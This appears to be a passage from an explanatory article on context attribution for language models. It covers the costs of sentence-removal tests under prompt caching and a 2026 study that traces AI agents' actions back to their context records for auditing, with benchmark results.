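The cached price applies only to text at the start of a prompt that matches an earlier prompt exactly. This is the same restriction as in AttriBoT, and for the same reason. Everything after the first difference is new to the model, even if the wording is identical. The type of removal therefore determines how much of the discount is left:

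- Sending the same shortened contract again keeps the discount on the whole prompt.
- Removing one sentence keeps it on everything before that sentence, which is half the contract on average. Sending each of the 100 versions once costs about 32 cents for input instead of 60.
- Random removals lose nearly all of it, because two randomly shortened contracts usually differ within the first few sentences.

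The question should come after the contract, because a different question at the start would keep the rest of the prompt from matching the cache. The company should also send the request with the full contract first and wait for the reply, so that later requests have a cached prompt to match. Caching may have other conditions, such as a minimum prompt length. The second stage of the paragraph method uses only about 650 tokens per prompt, and if the provider doesn't cache prompts that short, its input costs about $2.60 instead of 15 cents.

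Caching changes which design gives the best value. For a fixed number of replies, using a new random removal for each reply gives the most accurate scores but benefits least from the caching discount. Asking for ten replies to each of 320 removals costs less than half as much. This costs only about 85 cents more than asking for 100 replies to each of 32 removals, and it tests ten times as many combinations. With any of these designs, the company should fit the regression to the share of matching replies, because log-odds are infinite when every reply matches or none does.

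Fewer replies are enough if a single sentence decides the answer. Suppose the model answers "14 March" 95% of the time with the full contract, but only 20% of the time without clause 4. The company could remove each sentence in turn, ask for ten replies, and flag the sentence if five or fewer of them give that date. This test would catch clause 4 more than 99% of the time, with less than a 1% chance of flagging any of the 99 irrelevant sentences. With caching, it costs about $2.60. The test can't find a sentence that changes the probability by only a few percentage points, and it misses a date that appears in two sentences, because removing one leaves the other.

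Output accounts for $6.40 of the remaining $7.80 price for 320 removals. Asking for only the date would shorten the reply, but the provider would still charge for a reasoning model's hidden reasoning.

Asking for one reply to each of a few dozen removals takes far fewer queries but may not be enough. gSMILE works this way and did worse than chance in the comparison with RoPE-LIME. Asking the model to cite its source takes one call. A citation can show that a sentence supports the answer, but not that the model relied on it.

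### Tracing an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools, and its context is a record of instructions, messages and tool results. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace an agent's action back to that record. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. An auditor might ask which policy allowed the cancellation, or where the agent got the reservation number. These questions have different answers, so a single list of attribution scores for the action can't answer both.

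Their September 2026 study uses a small open-weight model to read the record, so the auditor doesn't need access to the agent's own model. The method first describes an alternative action that lacks the detail in question, such as going ahead without that reservation number. It then prompts the small model to choose between the real action and the alternative, and repeats the prompt with the labels swapped, which takes two forward passes in total. One backward pass then shows how strongly each token in the record affects the choice. The method gives more weight to tokens related to the auditor's question and combines the token scores for each step of the record.

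Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1 agents, with reviewed labels for the step where the relevant information first appeared. The table gives the results for two of the three small models.

| Method | Passes | Granite 3.3-2B, seconds | Granite 3.3-2B, correct first choice | Qwen3.5-2B, seconds | Qwen3.5-2B, correct first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64 forward | 16.0 | 37.6% | 9.9 | 42.4% |
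| Leave-one-out | About 41 forward | 12.9 | 32.5% | 9.6 | 45.2% |
| Gradient method | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.8 | 57.3% | 2.1 | 37.8% |

The gradient method was always faster, but its first choice was less accurate on Qwen. It was also given the auditor's question, an advantage unrelated to gradients that ContextCite and leave-one-out didn't have. Without the question, the gradient method still ranked the correct step higher than ContextCite did on Granite, but not on Qwen.

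Combining three small models raised the share of correct first choices to 64.5%. When the three disagreed, another small model chose among their top candidates. Large commercial models that were given the whole record and asked for the source did slightly worse. The best of those tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60.4%. The comparison didn't include any GPT-6 models. Claude was also slightly better at finding the steps between the source and the action.

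The combined system took 7.4 seconds per question on one A100 processor and generated no text. GPT-4.1 took 10.5 seconds and generated 70 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 14.1 seconds and generated 102, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 36.9 seconds and generated 2,500. The commercial models' times include network delays and depend on the providers' hardware, so the token counts are easier to compare.

The labels in this test show where information appears in the visible record, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from what caused the agent's model to act. If the reservation number appears in both the customer's message and a database result, the labelled source is whichever came first, even if the agent copied the number from the other. To find out which one the agent used, an auditor would still have to remove each in turn and rerun the agent's own model.
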